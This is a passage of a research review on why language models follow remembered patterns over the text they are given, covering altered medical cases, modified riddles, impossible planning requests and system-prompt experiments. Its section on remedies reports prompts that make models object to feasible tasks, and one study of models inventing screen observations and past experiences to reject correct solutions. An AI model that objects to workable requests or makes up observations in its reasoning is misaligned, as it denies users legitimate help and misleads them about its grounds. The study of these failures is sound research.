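Gemini 2.5 Pro's trap rate was 60.9% and GPT-5's was 51.9%, compared with 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 43.5% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't improve with scale, and that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they rely more on their first impression. In over a third of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the changed finding in its reasoning. In the rest, it mentioned the finding but didn't use it enough or explained it away.

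The charitable-reading account explains little here, because people don't write "deep vein thrombosis" by mistake when they mean "spontaneous pneumothorax", the medical term for this kind of collapsed lung.

### Does the trap rate favour weaker models?

A model can fall into the trap only if it solves the first case. Dividing by the number of solved cases accounts for this, but any other wrong diagnosis still counts as avoiding the trap, so a weak model can lower its trap rate by answering the changed case with some third disease.

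The table below separates these outcomes, based on the published figures. Its last three columns cover only the pairs whose first case the model solved, and the percentages are rounded.

| Model | First cases solved | Right on the changed case | Repeated the old diagnosis | Gave another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
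| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

GPT-5 had a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two were right equally often on the changed cases and differed only in which wrong answers they gave. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had the lowest trap rate of the 15 models, mainly because it so often named a third disease. The data therefore support the claim that stronger models were no more robust on this test, but not that strength makes a model more vulnerable, except perhaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even this comparison may be unfair to the stronger models, since they solve more of the hard original cases and the changed versions of those are probably hard too.

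The trap rate may also measure something other than attachment to the first diagnosis. A model that chose at random between the two diseases would have a trap rate of 50%. Some pairs are also less clear-cut than a puzzle. For example, a past clot makes a new one more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung in a young smoker with a family history of collapsed lungs.

However, the three judging models must have approved at least two thirds of the final pairs on average, yet they solved both halves of only 11% to 16% of those pairs. They could often accept the new diagnosis when someone proposed it, which is easier than finding it.

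Chen and colleagues also built a system that makes Qwen3-32B list the findings, look for evidence that separates the candidate diseases and check what findings to expect from each disease. The model could also draw on solved training cases from the same source. The share of first cases it solved rose from 40% to 69%. Among the pairs whose first case it solved, the share where it also got the changed case right, after the first diagnosis no longer fitted, rose only from 29% to 35%.

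### Stronger memory and greater ability

*MemoReason* (2026) tested the effect of memory more directly by replacing familiar facts in documents with fictitious ones. When the replacement changed the answer to a reasoning question, all nine models did significantly worse. When the answer stayed the same, only three did, so unfamiliar names can't explain most of the loss. The loss was modest. On arithmetic questions, the six models with a clear drop scored about 5 to 7 percentage points lower.

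The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on the altered riddles showed that memory alone doesn't determine the result. General ability might explain some such differences, and a July 2026 study found that it helps on a related task.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 requests that look like planning problems but are impossible to fulfil. One asks how many trips it takes to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and another asks how much change a supermarket will give a customer who pays with amusement-park tokens. The right response is to point out why the request is impossible instead of producing a plan. These requests are not altered versions of famous problems, so they test whether a model checks a premise when it has numbers it could use in a calculation.

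Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 (45.5%), Claude Opus 4.6 (44.5%) and GPT-5.4 (41.2%). The other eight models scored between 8.8% and 27.7%. Newer models weren't always better. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 14.4%, lower than the older DeepSeek R1 (23.8%).

The scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues kept a request only if a strong model failed it during development. The models they used for this were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Two of those four models still came top, although Claude Opus 4.7 also helped to write the requests and judge the answers during development, which may have given it an advantage.

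The marking was also strict. A model failed if it pointed out the problem and then produced the plan anyway, or if it noticed only after starting to calculate. The published rates imply that Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the problem at some point in about 80% of its answers and GLM-5.1 in about 78%, though these totals are approximate because the published categories add up to more than 100%. But GLM-5.1 usually went on to give the user a plan, so it scored only 27.1%. The main difference between these two models seems to be what they do after noticing.

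### What a prompt did for the car-wash question

The strongest results for prompting come from a single question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car-wash question 20 times under each of six system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

| System prompt | Answers that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
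| Role, plus facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 of 20 |
| Role, plus a four-step structure | 17 of 20 |
| Role, structure and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Role, structure, facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

The four steps were to describe the situation, state the task, choose an action and predict the result. They added no information, yet they helped far more than the facts about the car did. The improvement seems to have come from the second step. In all 17 correct answers under the four-step prompt, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there. This fits the unchecked-commitment account, since a model that writes down the goal first can check its choice against that goal.

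The benefit mostly disappeared in a more realistic setting. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly recommended driving in all 100 attempts with the same short prompt. When the four steps were part of a job-interview coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model never recommended driving with one user profile and did so in 6 of 20 attempts with another.

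The proposed explanation is that the long prompt included the instruction to "lead with specifics", so the model answered before it had reasoned. Jo, who ran all these tests, describes reasoning that follows a fixed answer as "advocacy". The main example, from a separate trial, fits this only partly, because the model's later reasoning corrected its early answer instead of defending it. The model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive.

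The experiment also didn't test the order of answer and reasoning separately, because the long prompt gave the model a different role, a word limit and many other rules. The model's thinking mode was off, so a hidden chain of thought couldn't have helped before the answer began. No trial gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question without a system prompt, so the four steps may have contributed little to its score of 100%.

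Testing one model on one question can still show that a failure isn't permanent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20 without being told anything new about the car. But repeating the question measures only how reliably the model answers that question. If a model makes no mistakes in n attempts, its true error rate on that question is probably below 3/n, or 3% for 100 attempts. That limit doesn't apply to other questions, especially puzzles whose deciding fact is already in the text.

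The car-wash question is also becoming less useful as a test. It drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News in early 2026, so later models may have learned the answer from such discussions.

### When a remedy goes too far

Prompts also helped on the impossible requests. When Wu and colleagues told models to check first whether the tools and conditions in a task met its basic physical requirements, GLM-5.1's score rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. A more rigid prompt that required a verdict on feasibility before anything else helped less.

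However, every request in the collection was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* avoids this problem by pairing each of 100 everyday choices, like the car-wash question, with a version in which the hidden constraint no longer applies. Ten models answered with four added prompts, such as an instruction to reason step by step or to list the preconditions of the task. On average, each prompt raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points where the constraint applied and lowered it by about 38 to 46 points where it didn't. The prompts made models mention the constraint in nearly every answer, whether or not it mattered.

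More thinking had a similar effect. The study gave four models thinking budgets of 256 to 16,384 tokens. Their accuracy stayed within 5 points of their scores without a budget when the constraint applied, but when it didn't, their accuracy was 22% or lower, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.4 without a budget. The size of the budget made almost no difference.

Thinking may not explain the whole of this collapse. DeepSeek R1 writes a long chain of thought by default, yet its accuracy also fell, from 76%. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs, such as the prompt or how the answers were processed. One small model, Qwen3-32B, marked all the answers, so a fault in the marking would have affected every result.

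The same risk applies to altered puzzles, because a model that has learned to expect trick changes might start to doubt ordinary problems. Any remedy therefore needs testing on the original puzzles too. With Qwen3-32B, shorter thinking failed that test. The "no typos" statement passed, but it removed only part of the failure.

### The newest models

No published study seems to have tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 on altered versions of famous problems, with or without long thinking. The most recent evidence about long thinking comes from November 2026, when Ding and colleagues studied the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 on the CAPTCHA puzzles. In 36 failed attempts, a model worked out all or most of the right solution and then rejected it. It made up an observation about the screen in 86% of these attempts and based its decision on invented past experience in 89%. Long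 thinking can therefore produce new reasons for a wrong belief as well as chances to correct it, though these puzzles had no altered premise.

The newest models do well on some unfamiliar tasks. In the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, a model has to discover the rules of game-like environments. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

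These results show that the models can solve problems for which they have no remembered solution. But ARC-AGI-3 is designed to be unfamiliar, so it doesn't test what happens when a problem closely resembles a famous one. A model could work out the rules of a new game and still answer a changed version of the cowboy riddle by saying that the horse is named Sunday.

Testing this would take few resources, but it would require new puzzles, since the published ones may already be in the training data. They would also need careful wording, because removing ambiguous questions eliminated most of the drop in the re-run of *GSM-Symbolic*.

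### Which predictions held

The prediction about memory was partly right. Remembered material does lead models to depart from the text they are given, but some models with strong memories resist this well, and the medical cases give no good evidence that stronger models are more vulnerable.

Better checking eliminated the failure only on the car-wash question, and only with a short prompt. In other cases it helped partially, and some of that improvement may reflect models objecting more readily. More thinking had no consistent effect, which is evidence against any explanation in which it always helps or always hurts.

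The prediction about clear wording did worst, since telling models that a problem was correct as written left most of the errors in place.
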